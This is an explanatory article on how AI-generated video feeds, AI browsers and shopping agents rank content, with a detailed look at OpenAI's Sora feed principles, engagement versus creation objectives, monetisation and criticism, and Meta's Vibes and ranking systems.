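# AI-generated video feeds, AI browsers and shopping agents: what they are built to maximise

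## The products, and the three ways engagement can shape generated content

AI-generated video feeds, AI browsers and shopping agents are consumer products that mostly reached the public in 2025 and 2026. A feed is a stream of items that a system selects and ranks for a user, who scrolls through them instead of requesting them. In an AI-generated video feed, a model has also made every item. An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in assistant that reads pages and can often act on them. A shopping agent searches for products, compares them and sometimes buys them for a user.

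Social networks order their feeds largely by engagement, meaning the reactions a service can log, such as watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. With generative models, a company could in principle also use these reactions to change the content itself, which older networks could not do. The central question about these products is whether companies do this or optimise only the system around the model.

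### The products

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, put its video feed, Vibes, in its Meta AI assistant app. According to Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025), users could make a clip from scratch or remix one from the feed by changing its visuals, style or music. Meta later tested Vibes as a separate app (Kumari, 2026, *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*), and a Meta help page still described Vibes apps and websites in late August 2026. Within about a week of Vibes' launch, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released Sora, a social app that runs on its video model Sora 2. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes similar remixing, plus a feature (first called "cameo", later "characters") that puts a consenting person's recorded likeness into generated scenes.

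Perplexity, an AI search company, at first restricted its browser Comet to subscribers of a $200-a-month plan and some people on a waiting list, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost* (2025). In November 2026, two Comet users sued, alleging that it kept collecting the addresses of sites they visited after they had switched the collection off, CNA reported in *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. The rival browser that OpenAI introduced in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) lasted less than ten months. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that Atlas's agentic browsing would move into a ChatGPT desktop app.

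The shopping assistants have changed more often. OpenAI began with Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, then turned towards merchants' own apps and product discovery, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026). It returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Amazon created Alexa for Shopping by combining its product assistant Rufus with the memory and preferences of its general assistant Alexa+, according to TuttoTech's *Amazon lancia Alexa per lo Shopping* (2026). Amazon says Alexa for Shopping had more than 400 million users in a year, according to Constantin's *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (2026). That count must include months when the assistant was still called Rufus, if the Japanese aggregator AiSeek is right to date the American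 launch to May 2026 in *Amazon、日本で買い物AIの名称を刷新* (2026).

Google's role in AI shopping is harder to date. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reported that Walmart would put its assistant, Sparky, inside Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT. In November 2026, Khaama Press listed Google among the companies developing shopping and payment services.

| Product | First release | State in December 2026 | Source |
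|---|---|---|---|
| Vibes (Meta) | September 2025 | Available, on evidence from late August 2026 | Meta, Meta |
| Sora app (OpenAI) | 30 September 2025 | Closed; unavailable since 26 April 2026 | OpenAI |
| Comet (Perplexity) | 9 July 2025 (limited); 2 October 2025 (free to all) | In use | PPC Land, CNA |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 21 October 2025, on macOS | Retired; closing date 9 August 2026 | OpenAI, Stan |
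| Shopping in ChatGPT (OpenAI) | September 2025 (Instant Checkout) | ChatGPT Wallet, since 13 November 2026, for a limited group of US Pro subscribers | Khaama Press, OpenAI |
| Alexa for Shopping (Amazon) | May 2026, in the US | Available; in Italy and Japan since November 2026 | AiSeek, TuttoTech |
| Shopping in Gemini (Google) | Walmart's plan for Sparky: March 2026 | Google's shopping and payment services in development as of November 2026 | Albu, Khaama Press |

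### How an ordinary feed chooses

A conventional feed selects and ranks content that already exists. Meta's transparency site describes how this works for the part of Facebook's feed that shows posts from the friends, Groups and Pages a user follows. The system gathers all the new posts the user could see and removes those flagged for breaking the rules. It then feeds thousands of signals about the user, the post and whoever posted it into prediction models, of which Meta says it has more than 100. Each model estimates one reaction, such as how likely the user is to click, comment or share, or how many seconds they will spend on a video. The system uses these estimates to calculate a relevance score for each post and sorts the posts by score. It then adds recommended posts from sources the user doesn't follow, and finally advertisements.

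The component that scores and orders items is the ranker. Meta's account gives no formula for combining the predictions, but the standard form is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,x)=\sum_k w_k\,P(\text{action } k \mid \text{user } u,\ \text{item } x)$$

Here *k* runs over the actions the service can log, *P* is the predicted probability that user *u* takes action *k* on item *x*, and *w* is the weight the operator gives that action. An unwelcome action, such as hiding a post, gets a negative weight. For a quantity like watch time, the predicted number of seconds replaces the probability.

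In an invented example, a ranker scores two clips for the same viewer. For a car chase, it predicts a 60% chance that the viewer watches to the end, a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a remix. For a dancing teapot, the figures are 30%, 6% and 5%. If every action has a weight of 1, the chase scores 0.66 and the teapot 0.41. If the weight on remixing rises to 10, the scores become 0.75 and 0.86. With the other weights still at 1, the teapot ranks first whenever the remix weight is above 7.25.

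Those two rankings used the same viewer and the same predictions, and differed only in their weights. A weight is a decision about how many views a remix is worth, and somebody would have to make that decision even if every prediction were accurate. The weights therefore reflect what the operator wants. (Only their ratios matter, since doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged.) An operator that wants people to make things can put most of the weight on remixing. This produces a creation objective, a ranking target that favours items likely to make the viewer produce something. OpenAI described its aim for Sora in roughly those terms.

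Reading a feed's goal from its weights has limits. Operators often adjust weights by experiment, keeping whichever setting brings more people back the following month. In that case, the goal is return visits, and the weights are a means to it. The weighted sum can also include more than engagement. Meta surveys people on whether a post was worth their time and uses the answers to train some of its predictions. It also varies each prediction's influence by person and type of post, so no single list of weights would describe its feed completely.

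### How a generator differs

The generator is the model that makes the content. Engineers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and they commonly train a video model to recover clean footage from footage with added noise. Both methods reward output that resembles the training data. A later stage usually rewards output that people prefer. Raters compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and engineers adjust the generator so that its output gets higher scores from the reward model.

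"Prefer" can mean different things. A paid rater judges which of two clips follows the prompt more faithfully, while a viewer shows a preference by letting one clip run and flicking past the other. Companies describe their generators in terms of the qualities raters judge. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*, published in July 2026, advertises faithful instruction-following in the image model and visual fidelity in the video model, and OpenAI stressed physical accuracy and control in Sora 2. These descriptions cover what the models are good at, but they don't show which data went into the reward.

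If a million people watch a generated clip, the platform records the views, but the trained video model's parameters stay the same. The next user who types the same prompt gets the same kind of clip unless someone uses the view count to train the model or choose among its outputs. Personal data can reach a generator even if engagement data doesn't. Muse Image draws on Instagram for what Meta calls social context, which makes information about people part of the input, but the measure of a good image could still be how closely it matches the request.

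In mathematical terms the ranker solves a search problem. It has a pool of items and returns the one with the highest score, and it can't show a clip that nobody has made. Training a generator for engagement would solve another problem, that of finding the parameters θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid \text{prompt})}\,[\,r(x)\,]$$

where *x* is a clip that the model produces for a prompt and *r(x)* is the engagement that a reward model predicts for it. This shifts the whole range of clips that come into existence, including the ones that no ranker ever handles.

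Tuning a generator for engagement is harder to undo than ranking its clips for engagement. An operator can change a ranker's weights and have a different feed the same afternoon, but a tendency inside a generator stays until someone retrains the model, and it also affects every other product that uses the model. For a single viewer on a single evening, the distinction may matter little. Clips are cheap to generate, so the pool can become enormous, and a ranker with ten million clips to choose from may well find one as gripping as anything a specially tuned model would have made.

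### Three ways for engagement to act

Engagement can shape what people see in a feed of generated clips in three ways: the platform can rank clips by engagement, people who write prompts can imitate clips that drew high engagement, and the generator itself can be optimised for engagement.

Ranking is a familiar mechanism, now applied to generated content. O'Brien (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'* that Sora and Vibes both recommended new videos based on what people had already engaged with. Meta has taken the same approach to games that users build by prompting. Their reach depends on player engagement, stability and retention (the share of players who come back), according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Hits One-Year High*. Company documents are good evidence for ranking, and outsiders can also test for it.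 If the stock of clips stays the same, two accounts with different viewing histories should still receive different selections, and those selections should change when the operator changes the ranking weights.

Imitation happens when people copy what does well. Someone who notices that teapots are popular prompts for more teapots, which changes the supply of content without changing the model. The remix button reduces copying to a couple of taps, and money can encourage it, since the makers of Meta's most successful prompted games qualify for payouts. Meta's ranking on ordinary Facebook also considers how engagement affects what people post. It predicts how likely a user's interactions are to encourage a Page's administrator to share more content that the user would value.

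Software now also helps makers identify what performs well. Engadget's *Meta introduces a new AI assistant for its Instagram creators* describes a chatbot in Meta's video-editing app Edits that uses a creator's views, likes, shares and retention figures to suggest concepts, opening hooks and captions for new videos. A person still decides what to make, and the article doesn't imply that the figures are used to retrain the model. To demonstrate imitation, a researcher would look for prompts that drift towards whatever did well the previous week while the generator stays the same. A stronger test would hide the view counts from a random half of the makers and check whether their prompts drift less.

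Engineers can optimise a generator for engagement in two ways. They can update the model, either with a reward model that predicts watch time or by training the next version on the most-watched clips. Or they can leave the model unchanged, generate several drafts for each request, and deliver the one with the highest predicted engagement. The second method has a strong effect even with few drafts. On average, the best of *n* independent drafts falls at the *n*/(*n*+1) quantile of the model's outputs for predicted engagement, which is about the 80th percentile for 4 drafts and the 94th for 16. This resembles ranking, except that users can't find the rejected drafts and assume the selected one is the model's ordinary output.

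This is the only one of the three mechanisms that makes the model itself an engagement optimiser, if the draft-picker counts as part of the model that the user deals with. It is also the hardest to establish from outside. Outsiders can run a fixed set of prompts before and after an update to see whether the output has moved towards the features that hold viewers. Ordinary preference training could also cause such a shift, because raters and viewers like many of the same things (sharp images, faces, movement). Firm evidence would be a document or an insider's account that names viewing data as a training source, or a record of how the system picks among drafts.

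Feedback buttons are weaker evidence than they look. On its help page, Meta invites users to give a thumbs up or down to the way Meta AI completed a remix, but doesn't explain what it does with the ratings. The ratings also record whether the maker got what they asked for, rather than whether an audience kept watching.

### Tasks end, feeds do not

An assistant working on a task has a natural stopping point. In OpenAI's example of agent mode in Atlas, a user planning a dinner party supplies a recipe, and the agent finds a grocery shop, fills a basket and places the order. The longer this takes, the less useful the product is, whereas a feed's operator may welcome more time spent. A feed has no natural stopping point, so any limit has to come from outside it, as when OpenAI set a default daily cap on the number of clips teenagers could see in Sora.

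One product can contain both an agent that carries out errands and a list of suggestions. The opening page of Atlas suggested what to do next, such as returning to earlier pages, digging deeper into a topic or looking at related ideas. Alexa for Shopping can alert people to newly arrived products, according to Punto Informatico's *Alexa for Shopping*. A list of suggestions needs a ranker, which can have an engagement objective even if the agent has none.

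Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, reported that Perplexity had started requiring credits for Comet to control the browser. A company that charges this way presumably gains when its agent does more work, whether or not anyone is looking at the screen.

The more likely target for a shopping agent is sales. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025 and then ended the pilot. Albu reported that conversion, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was roughly three times lower inside ChatGPT than among people who clicked through to Walmart's own site. Maximising sales means putting nearly all the weight in the ranking formula on one action, the purchase, perhaps multiplied by what the seller earns from it. If sellers paid for better positions, that would add another term. The customer's goal only partly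 overlaps with this, because the best advice is sometimes to buy nothing, and an agent scored only on sales gets no credit for giving it.

Amazon's assistant does have functions that can delay or prevent a sale. TuttoTech reports that it shows up to a year of price history, so shoppers can check whether a discount is real. TuttoTech also says it can help with a washing machine's error code before anyone calls a technician, though the same answer can offer spare parts. These functions are consistent with a retailer valuing customer loyalty over several years, but they are not evidence of how the assistant ranks the products it recommends.

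For now, the user's approval is the last step of the task. With ChatGPT Wallet, buyers must review the merchant, items, total and card before each payment, but OpenAI plans to let them authorise purchases in advance within limits on spending, category and period. Few people seem to be shopping through agents yet. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* mentions that DoorDash and Uber have had relatively few orders from agents. Retailers are already contesting who runs the assistant, and a retailer that supplies it can choose how to measure its success. Amazon, for example, blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store, citing privacy and security, while steering customers towards Alexa.

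## How Sora's feed chose what to show

Sora has closed, but OpenAI's description of the app's ranker is still online. The fullest account, *The Sora feed philosophy* (OpenAI, 2026), is dated 3 February, about four months after the launch. It describes which signals the ranker could use and what OpenAI wanted from it. OpenAI published no weights, so outsiders know roughly what went into a clip's score but not how much each signal counted.

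### The signals

A clip appeared in the feed only if its maker chose to share it. OpenAI said it might use the following signals to decide which clips each person saw.

| Kind of signal | Examples OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| The viewer's activity on Sora | Posts, followed accounts, likes, comments, remixes; general location, such as the city |
| The viewer's activity elsewhere | ChatGPT history, unless the viewer turned this off |
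| Reactions to the clip | Views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less of the same |
| The clip's author | Follower count, other posts, engagement with past posts |
| Safety | Whether the clip broke the rules or was unsuitable |

OpenAI said only that the feed "may" use these signals, so some could have had no effect, and the ranker could have used others that OpenAI didn't list. Most of the listed signals are standard in older feeds, including follower counts and past engagement, which favour people who already have an audience.

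The list includes views but doesn't include watch time by name. OpenAI didn't define a view, which could be a simple count or could depend on how long the clip played. Clips lasted ten seconds at launch, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network*, so ten minutes of steady watching would produce about sixty views. A ranker built to maximise views would therefore also tend to keep people scrolling, even without watch-time data.

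OpenAI said it might use these signals to predict whether a clip was something the viewer would "like to see and riff off". Riffing off a clip means making something in response to it, most directly a remix, so the prediction covers both watching and making. OpenAI didn't explain how it combined the two. At launch, it had also said that the default feed leaned heavily towards people the user followed or interacted with.

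Clips also had to satisfy OpenAI's content rules. The company checked prompts and outputs when a user made a clip, scanned the feed with automated tools and had human reviewers look at reports. Its list of removable content included violence, hatred, sexual material and low-quality clips made mainly as engagement bait. The rule against engagement bait targeted people who gamed the ranker, but it must have been hard to apply, because a system that rewards remixing may barely distinguish clips made to solicit remixes from jokes that people want to remix.

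### Steering, polls and limits

OpenAI used its existing language models to build what it called a new class of recommender, which users could instruct in ordinary words. A user could ask for animal videos, for example, and the ranking would change. OpenAI didn't publish the mechanism. In a simple design, a language model would compare the request with a text description of each clip, such as the prompt used to make it, and raise the clip's score according to how closely the two matched. The usual predictions would still determine the order of the animal videos.

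People can use typed requests to express preferences that their viewing history can't show. Someone may watch quarrels for an hour and still, when asked, prefer something calm. In his launch blog post, *Sora 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that people might ask for relaxing or energising videos, for a single interest, or for a feed that lasted only a set time. He expected detailed instructions in natural language to come "eventually", but OpenAI said in its own launch post that it had already built a recommender that users could instruct. Both accounts could be true if the early version handled only short requests. OpenAI didn't say in either post how far a request could outweigh the default ranking.

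OpenAI also said that Sora would periodically ask users about their wellbeing and offer them the option to adjust their feed. It didn't say that users' answers would affect the ranking, as answers to Facebook's surveys do. As OpenAI described it, unhappy users had to adjust the feed themselves.

The feed also sometimes interrupted scrolling with a panel suggesting that viewers make a video themselves. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, said in *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, that this might happen after someone had watched a couple of videos on one subject. He contrasted the panel, which gave viewers a small decision to make, with casinos, where, as he recalled from an article, curved paths and a lack of windows keep visitors from ever having to make one. The panel also advertised the generator, the part of the app that OpenAI later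 charged for.

OpenAI set firmer limits for teenagers but described them inconsistently. The launch post described a daily cap on the clips they could watch, while OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published the same day, described limits on how much they could continuously scroll. A limit on continuous scrolling may only impose a pause, rather than end viewing until the next day. FutureFive New Zealand noted that OpenAI didn't specify the thresholds.

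Through ChatGPT, parents could choose a non-personalised feed, manage direct messages and override the scrolling limits, so they could loosen restrictions as well as tighten them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), OpenAI told reporters before the launch that parents could decide whether a teenager's feed should be interrupted. A non-personalised feed could still be ranked, for example by popularity.

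Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that rates media for families, called these controls minimal and rated Sora an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers. Its main complaints were about deepfakes and dangerous material presented in a cheerful style. It also pointed out that parents couldn't see what their children were making or who had access to their likeness. These gaps are serious because Sora's operator wanted people to create videos, and the parental controls dealt mostly with watching and messaging.

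### What OpenAI said the feed was for

At launch, OpenAI said it had designed the Sora app to maximise creation rather than consumption and was not optimising for time spent in the feed. It wanted to avoid what it called "RL-sloptimized feeds". RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and "slop" is a common insult for low-quality generated content. The phrase could describe either a ranker or a video generator that learns to hold attention. The remedies OpenAI listed (steering, polls, and preferences for familiar people and inspiring clips) all act on the feed, and none restricts how engineers may train the generator.

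Altman's post set out four principles: Sora should optimise for users' long-term satisfaction, encourage them to control their feed, prioritise creation and help people achieve their long-term goals. OpenAI's feed document, which describes the ranking, also has four principles. It shares control and creation with Altman's list, but its other two are connection between people and a balance of safety with freedom. It omits long-term satisfaction, the first item on Altman's list.

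The gap may exist because long-term satisfaction is hard to use as a training signal. A ranker has to score a clip immediately, and it learns from whether its earlier predictions came true. Remixes and likes arrive within minutes. A person's judgement of whether Sora improved their life arrives months later and covers thousands of clips, so it provides almost no information about any one of them. To pursue long-term satisfaction, engineers would need a quick signal that correlates with it, and remixes are an obvious candidate. When OpenAI published its principles, it included no evidence on whether remixing correlates with satisfaction.

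Altman attached a test to the principle. Most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their life was better than it would have been without Sora. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would discontinue the service. This commitment is unusual for a social app, but it is loose because Altman didn't say who would ask users the question, whether former users would count, or whether anyone outside OpenAI would see the answers.

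The result could depend on which users are counted. If 1,000 people join, 900 stop using the app and 80 of the remaining 100 say Sora improved their lives, it passes among current users, but those 80 are only 8% of everyone who tried it. A majority rule also lets an app pass when 51% of users are slightly better off and 49% are much worse off. Users can't know what their lives would have been like without Sora, either. OpenAI could have estimated this by withholding the app from a random group of applicants for six months and comparing them with applicants who got it, which would have been easy while people needed an invitation to join. Sora closed less than a month after its first users could have reached the six-month mark.

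Under Altman's principle on long-term goals, Sora would show fitness videos to people who wanted to get fit and help people who wanted to start a business. But if someone truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help with that too. He said the company wanted people to use the app if they thought their time was well spent, and didn't want to be paternalistic about what that meant. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app* described the passage as a hedge that put responsibility back on the user.

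The damage the exception does depends on how the system decides what somebody truly wants, which Altman's post leaves open. If a person has to type a request for angry videos, the default feed can still favour creation, and Altman's appeal to choice is reasonable. If the ranker infers the wish from an evening of angry scrolling, the exception applies to anyone who scrolls compulsively, and the feed becomes an ordinary engagement feed for the people OpenAI said it worried about.

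### A worked example

The effect of a creation objective is easiest to see with invented numbers. Clip A holds viewers for 9 seconds on average, and 1% of them remix it. Clip B holds them for 5 seconds, and 4% remix it. If the ranker sorts by seconds watched, A comes first. Now suppose it uses this score:

$$\text{score} = 0.1 \times \text{seconds} + 100 \times P(\text{remix})$$

Clip A gets 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 and clip B gets 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, so B comes first. Multiplying the predicted seconds by the predicted chance of a remix instead also puts B first (0.20 against 0.09).

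These weights make one remix worth 1,000 seconds of viewing, or nearly 17 minutes. That is generous, and B would still rank first if the operator valued a remix at anything above about 133 seconds, because for every hundred viewers A gets 400 more seconds of viewing than B but 3 fewer remixes. OpenAI said that it favoured creation, but no outsider could check whether its weights were above or below such a threshold.

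OpenAI's principles "favour creation" and "favour connection" can conflict when the feed prefers clips from familiar people. If a friend made A and a stranger made B, any bonus above 2.6 points for a friend's clip puts A back on top. The viewer then gets the clip that is less likely to inspire a remix, although the ranking still follows the connection principle.

### Instagram had started with similar aims

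Thomas Dimson, an engineering lead on Sora, had spent about seven years at Instagram working on its early recommender systems. He told Sequoia Capital that Instagram introduced ranking because chronological order rewarded constant posting. Each new post went to the top of every follower's feed, so a small group of accounts that posted constantly crowded out people's friends.

Dimson's example was National Geographic posting 20 times a day while a friend posts one picture of a cup of coffee. If those 21 posts arrive in random order and the reader looks at the latest ten, the friend's picture is among them 48% of the time. Following a few more busy accounts makes the reader much less likely to see it. To fix this, readers could unfollow accounts they partly liked, or Instagram could change the order of posts. Dimson thought one could practically prove that a growing platform must eventually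 take control of which posts people see.

Dimson said Instagram's early tests showed fairly unambiguously that people saw more from those they cared about and also posted more, which he called unusual. He gave no figures and was defending his own work, but the account is plausible. It is also awkward for Sora, because Instagram's ranking also began by favouring friends and increased creation. Dimson said the trouble came later, when Instagram opened the feed to more content from strangers and the pressure to sell advertising became very strong. A company that earns money from advertisements has a reason to favour what he called "blind consumption", and people who scroll mindlessly may create less.

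Dimson concluded that incentives matter most, and said that Sora's incentive was to encourage creation. His history also shows that a ranker's original purpose gives little protection, because Instagram could keep the same technology while changing what it was for, and users would have had trouble noticing when it happened. OpenAI reserved the same freedom when it wrote in its feed document that it would adjust the details as it learned from real use. Some adjustment was unavoidable because, as Dimson pointed out, it is hard to write a recommender before there is data on what people do with the product.

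### What the launch figures measured

Sahai argued that optimising for creation was working. He told Sequoia Capital that almost everyone who got past the invitation stage created something on their first day. When people came back, they created something about 70% of the time, and about 30% of people posted to the feed. Users were generating almost seven million clips a day. These are OpenAI's own figures from the app's first weeks, given in conversation without definitions or a data table.

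The figures are still striking compared with Instagram. Dimson said in the same interview that getting people to create there was "impossible", because filming something takes effort and equipment, whereas a Sora user could type a sentence. But almost any ranking of the feed might have produced a first-day rate near 100%, because the first users had sought out an invitation to an app famous for making videos, and the sign-up process asked them to record their own likeness for use in clips.

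The 70% figure is a share of return visits, not of users. If ten enthusiasts each came back ten times and made something every time, while 43 other people came back once and only watched, creation would happen on 100 of 143 returns, or 70%, although only 19% of the returning users created anything. Sora had at least one such enthusiast on its staff, Dimson, who said he had publicly posted about 11,000 generations. The 30% of users who posted is a better measure of how many people contributed to the feed, but Sahai gave no period for that number either.

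OpenAI would have needed a comparison to show that the ranker caused these figures. It could have randomly assigned some users to a feed ordered by watch time and others to the creation-weighted feed, then compared how much each group created and how long each stayed. Sahai reported no such comparison. He also called the figures a testament to how much fun the model was, which is a different explanation for them.

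### Creation as a kind of engagement

Remixes are a form of engagement, so a ranking that favours predicted remixes has, strictly speaking, an engagement objective. Views, likes and comments also remained among the inputs. In *Sora update #1*, posted within days of the launch, Altman himself described the clips people made with copyrighted characters as "interactive fan fiction" and a new kind of "engagement" that rights holders hoped to benefit from.

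A feed that maximises creation could differ from one that maximises watch time, depending partly on what happens after the remix. Each new clip can also go into the feed and be watched. In the invented example, B brings in more total watch time than A once an average remix adds more than 133 seconds of viewing, and 27 people watching for 5 seconds each would be enough. An operator who cared only about total watch time would then also show B first, and nobody could tell the two objectives apart from the order of those clips.

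Altman wrote that people were making a lot of videos for very small audiences, so many remixes probably had fewer than 27 viewers. But averages in social feeds depend heavily on a few hits, and one remix with 10,000 views would make up for several hundred that nobody watched. Videos also took a few minutes each to generate when Platformer tried the app, and Sora sent a notification when each one was ready. The notification gave people who had left the app while waiting a reason to come back, which would also serve the aims of an ordinary engagement feed.

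A feed that maximises viewing favours suspense, shock and anything else that delays the next swipe, while one that maximises remixing favours clips that people can easily make their own, with a simple premise and room to add another person's face. Dimson said that by inspiration he meant meme culture and jokes that people want to riff on, more than beautiful or elegant scenes. The Decoder expected content that felt interchangeable and shallow, which it blamed on ranking for quick reactions. Maximising remixing could well lead to repetitive content too, since a remix is designed to resemble its source and some clips were remixed in long chains.

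Making a silly video with a friend seems a better way to spend ten minutes than watching sixty of them. OpenAI also interrupted the scroll with panels, which would be an odd choice for a company that wanted only to lengthen today's sessions. The objective OpenAI described was still engagement, though of a more active kind, and at least one of its design decisions was consistent with that aim. How closely the ranking followed it depends on weights that the company never published.

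### Charging for the making

When OpenAI launched Sora, it wrote that many problems with other apps came from ways of making money that conflict with users' wellbeing. It said its only plan for making money from Sora was to eventually let people pay for an extra video when demand exceeded the available computing power.

Altman wrote in his update that people were generating far more per user than expected and that OpenAI would "somehow" have to make money from video generation. He wanted to share some of the revenue with rights holders who allowed their characters in the app. On 30 October 2025, OpenAI began selling ten extra generations for $4, on top of 30 free ones a day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI now sells extra Sora credits for $4*. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, called the existing economics "completely unsustainable" and said the free allowance would eventually have to shrink.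 The Decoder's *OpenAI moves Sora to paid model, discovers concept of paying for content* reported that he also imagined rights holders charging extra for the use of popular characters and people.

All of these charges are for making videos, and none depends on how long anyone watches. This replaces the incentive that Dimson blamed for Instagram's decline with an incentive to get people to make more videos. While generation was free, every remix that the feed inspired used computing power that OpenAI had to pay for and brought in no revenue, whereas showing an existing clip again cost very little. Favouring creation was therefore expensive, which is some evidence that the company was sincere about it, or that it was willing to pay for growth. Once people paid 40 cents for each generation beyond the allowance, inspiring them to make videos also promoted sales, because a ranker that predicts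 who will remix a clip also predicts who may soon run out of free generations.

The incentives might still have suited users better than advertising does. People notice when they spend $4 and can decide it wasn't worth it, whereas they are less likely to notice an hour lost to scrolling because nobody bills them for it. But a company that profits when people create videos has no more reason than one that sells advertising to tell them they have had enough.

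### The critics, outside and inside OpenAI

Much of the early criticism concerned the app's existence. In the first week, Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* collected replies that called the app slop and a betrayal of OpenAI's mission to build AI that benefits humanity. One post contrasted Altman's recent appeal for trillions of dollars to cure cancer with his launch of a video feed. Altman replied that almost all of the company's research effort still went towards artificial general intelligence, but that it was also nice to make people smile with new products and "hopefully make some money", given how much computing power the company needed. He explained why OpenAI would want a popular app but said little about how it should rank its videos.

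Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and attention, argued in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that Sora took TikTok's purified engagement and removed the last traces of human agency. This poorly describes an app in which users wrote prompts and put their friends into scenes, unless most of them ended up only watching. Newport also assumed that OpenAI intended to sell advertisements against the clips, but its announced plan did not include this. He made a stronger point about cost, noting that TikTok spends far less to run its service and can afford to pay its creators, while OpenAI had to pay for every clip that Sora's users generated.

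Under the heading "Same mechanics, different promise", The Decoder objected more specifically that Sora had heavy personalisation, emotional triggers, short videos and quick feedback, all of which critics associate with addictive apps. OpenAI employees said in the launch broadcast that they had designed the app to look familiar, and Platformer found it very close to TikTok, Instagram's Reels and YouTube Shorts. OpenAI responded to this kind of criticism by saying that Sora's ranking had a different goal. That may have been true, but users arriving from TikTok already had scrolling habits, and the vertical feed made it easy to keep scrolling.

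Some of the feed's pull may come from the clips themselves. Jose Marichal, a political scientist at California Lutheran University, told O'Brien that AI videos draw people in because they are implausible but look realistic. If he is right, even a feed in random order would hold attention for a while, and changing the ranking goal could remove only part of the effect.

Some people inside the company were uneasy too, though the public evidence is indirect. The Information reported that about 630 of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees had previously worked at Meta, and that many staff were concerned about the trend. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications and a former head of Facebook, told her first all-hands meeting that she wanted to do things differently from Meta. Two current employees described the meeting, and not everyone there was reassured.

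The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, summarising the same investigation, added that an internal task force had surveyed staff on whether OpenAI was becoming "too much like Meta", and that people inside the company had objected to Sora as addictive and poorly moderated. Altman defended the strategy, saying there would always be a place for fun, lighthearted content, even in an age of superintelligent AI.

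Three former OpenAI employees told NPR they weren't surprised that the company launched a social app, because investors were pressing it to impress the world again as it had with ChatGPT (Michigan Public, 2025). Their inside knowledge makes their view of the company's motives worth considering, and the outside pressure they describe resembles what Dimson described at Instagram. However, none of these reports describes anyone at OpenAI raising the weight on watch time or lowering the weight on remixes.

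## How Meta's Vibes feed works and what Meta's ranking rewards

Meta has published far less about how it ranks Vibes than OpenAI did about Sora. Most of the evidence comes from Meta's older apps, because Meta has documented their ranking systems and tells investors how much extra viewing those systems produce. This evidence is relevant to Vibes partly because clips made in Vibes also circulate on Facebook and Instagram.

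### From the Vibes feed to Instagram

Meta placed Vibes at the centre of the Meta AI app, which people also use to talk to its assistant and manage its AI glasses. The feed could therefore reach people who had installed the app for something else, whereas Sora's first users had to seek an invitation to a video app. At launch, Meta said the feed would become more personalised over time, but did not say what the personalisation would be based on. On a later help page, Meta says that in some regions it can use people's interactions with its AI products to personalise content and ads.

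Everything in the feed is AI-generated video. Users can't post a still image unless they animate it first, according to Meta's posting instructions. Every post is public and goes to the feeds of both the Meta AI app and the separate Vibes app, where anyone can remix it.

Making a clip can take very little effort. To edit an uploaded video, the user trims it to ten seconds, picks from ready-made options for clothes, location or style, and taps a button. People can also appear in one another's clips, as they could in Sora. According to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, users can let mutual followers or everyone on the two apps use their likeness. Meta notifies users when someone does this and lets them delete the result. Blocking someone stops them from making new clips of the user, but earlier ones stay up unless the user deletes them.

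Users can cross-post their clips to Stories and Reels on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who sees a Meta AI video on Instagram can also tap through and remix it in the Meta AI app. A popular clip can therefore lead Instagram viewers to make clips of their own and post them back to Instagram. This means Instagram's ranker influences which clips people copy, whatever the Vibes ranker is designed to favour.

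Other companies supplied the early models. The marketing trade site Influencer Marketing Hub identified the suppliers as Midjourney and Black Forest Labs in *Meta Launches Vibes*. Meta announced its own models, Muse Image and Muse Video, in July 2026. Later that month, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, listed Muse Image among recently shipped models but did not list Muse Video.

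On the same call, Zuckerberg introduced Meta One, a subscription that provides more tools and AI features across Meta's apps. Engadget reported that its plans raise usage limits and cost up to $499 a month. Zuckerberg didn't mention Vibes when he introduced it, so it's unclear whether subscribers can generate more Vibes clips.

### The nearest documented ranker

Meta explains its ranking in documents called system cards, each describing one AI system. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* links to 30 of them, including those for Facebook's comments and dating feature, but none for Vibes or the Meta AI app. The list is dated December 2023, almost two years before Vibes appeared, so Meta may simply not have updated it.

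The closest match is Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, last updated in March 2025. It describes Facebook's Video tab, where people watch clips from creators they may not follow. The system first gathers candidate videos, based partly on what the viewer has recently watched and engaged with. A lightweight model reduces these to about 1,000, and other models predict how the viewer will respond. The system then scores and ranks the top 200. Finally, it checks whether any need what Meta calls integrity measures.

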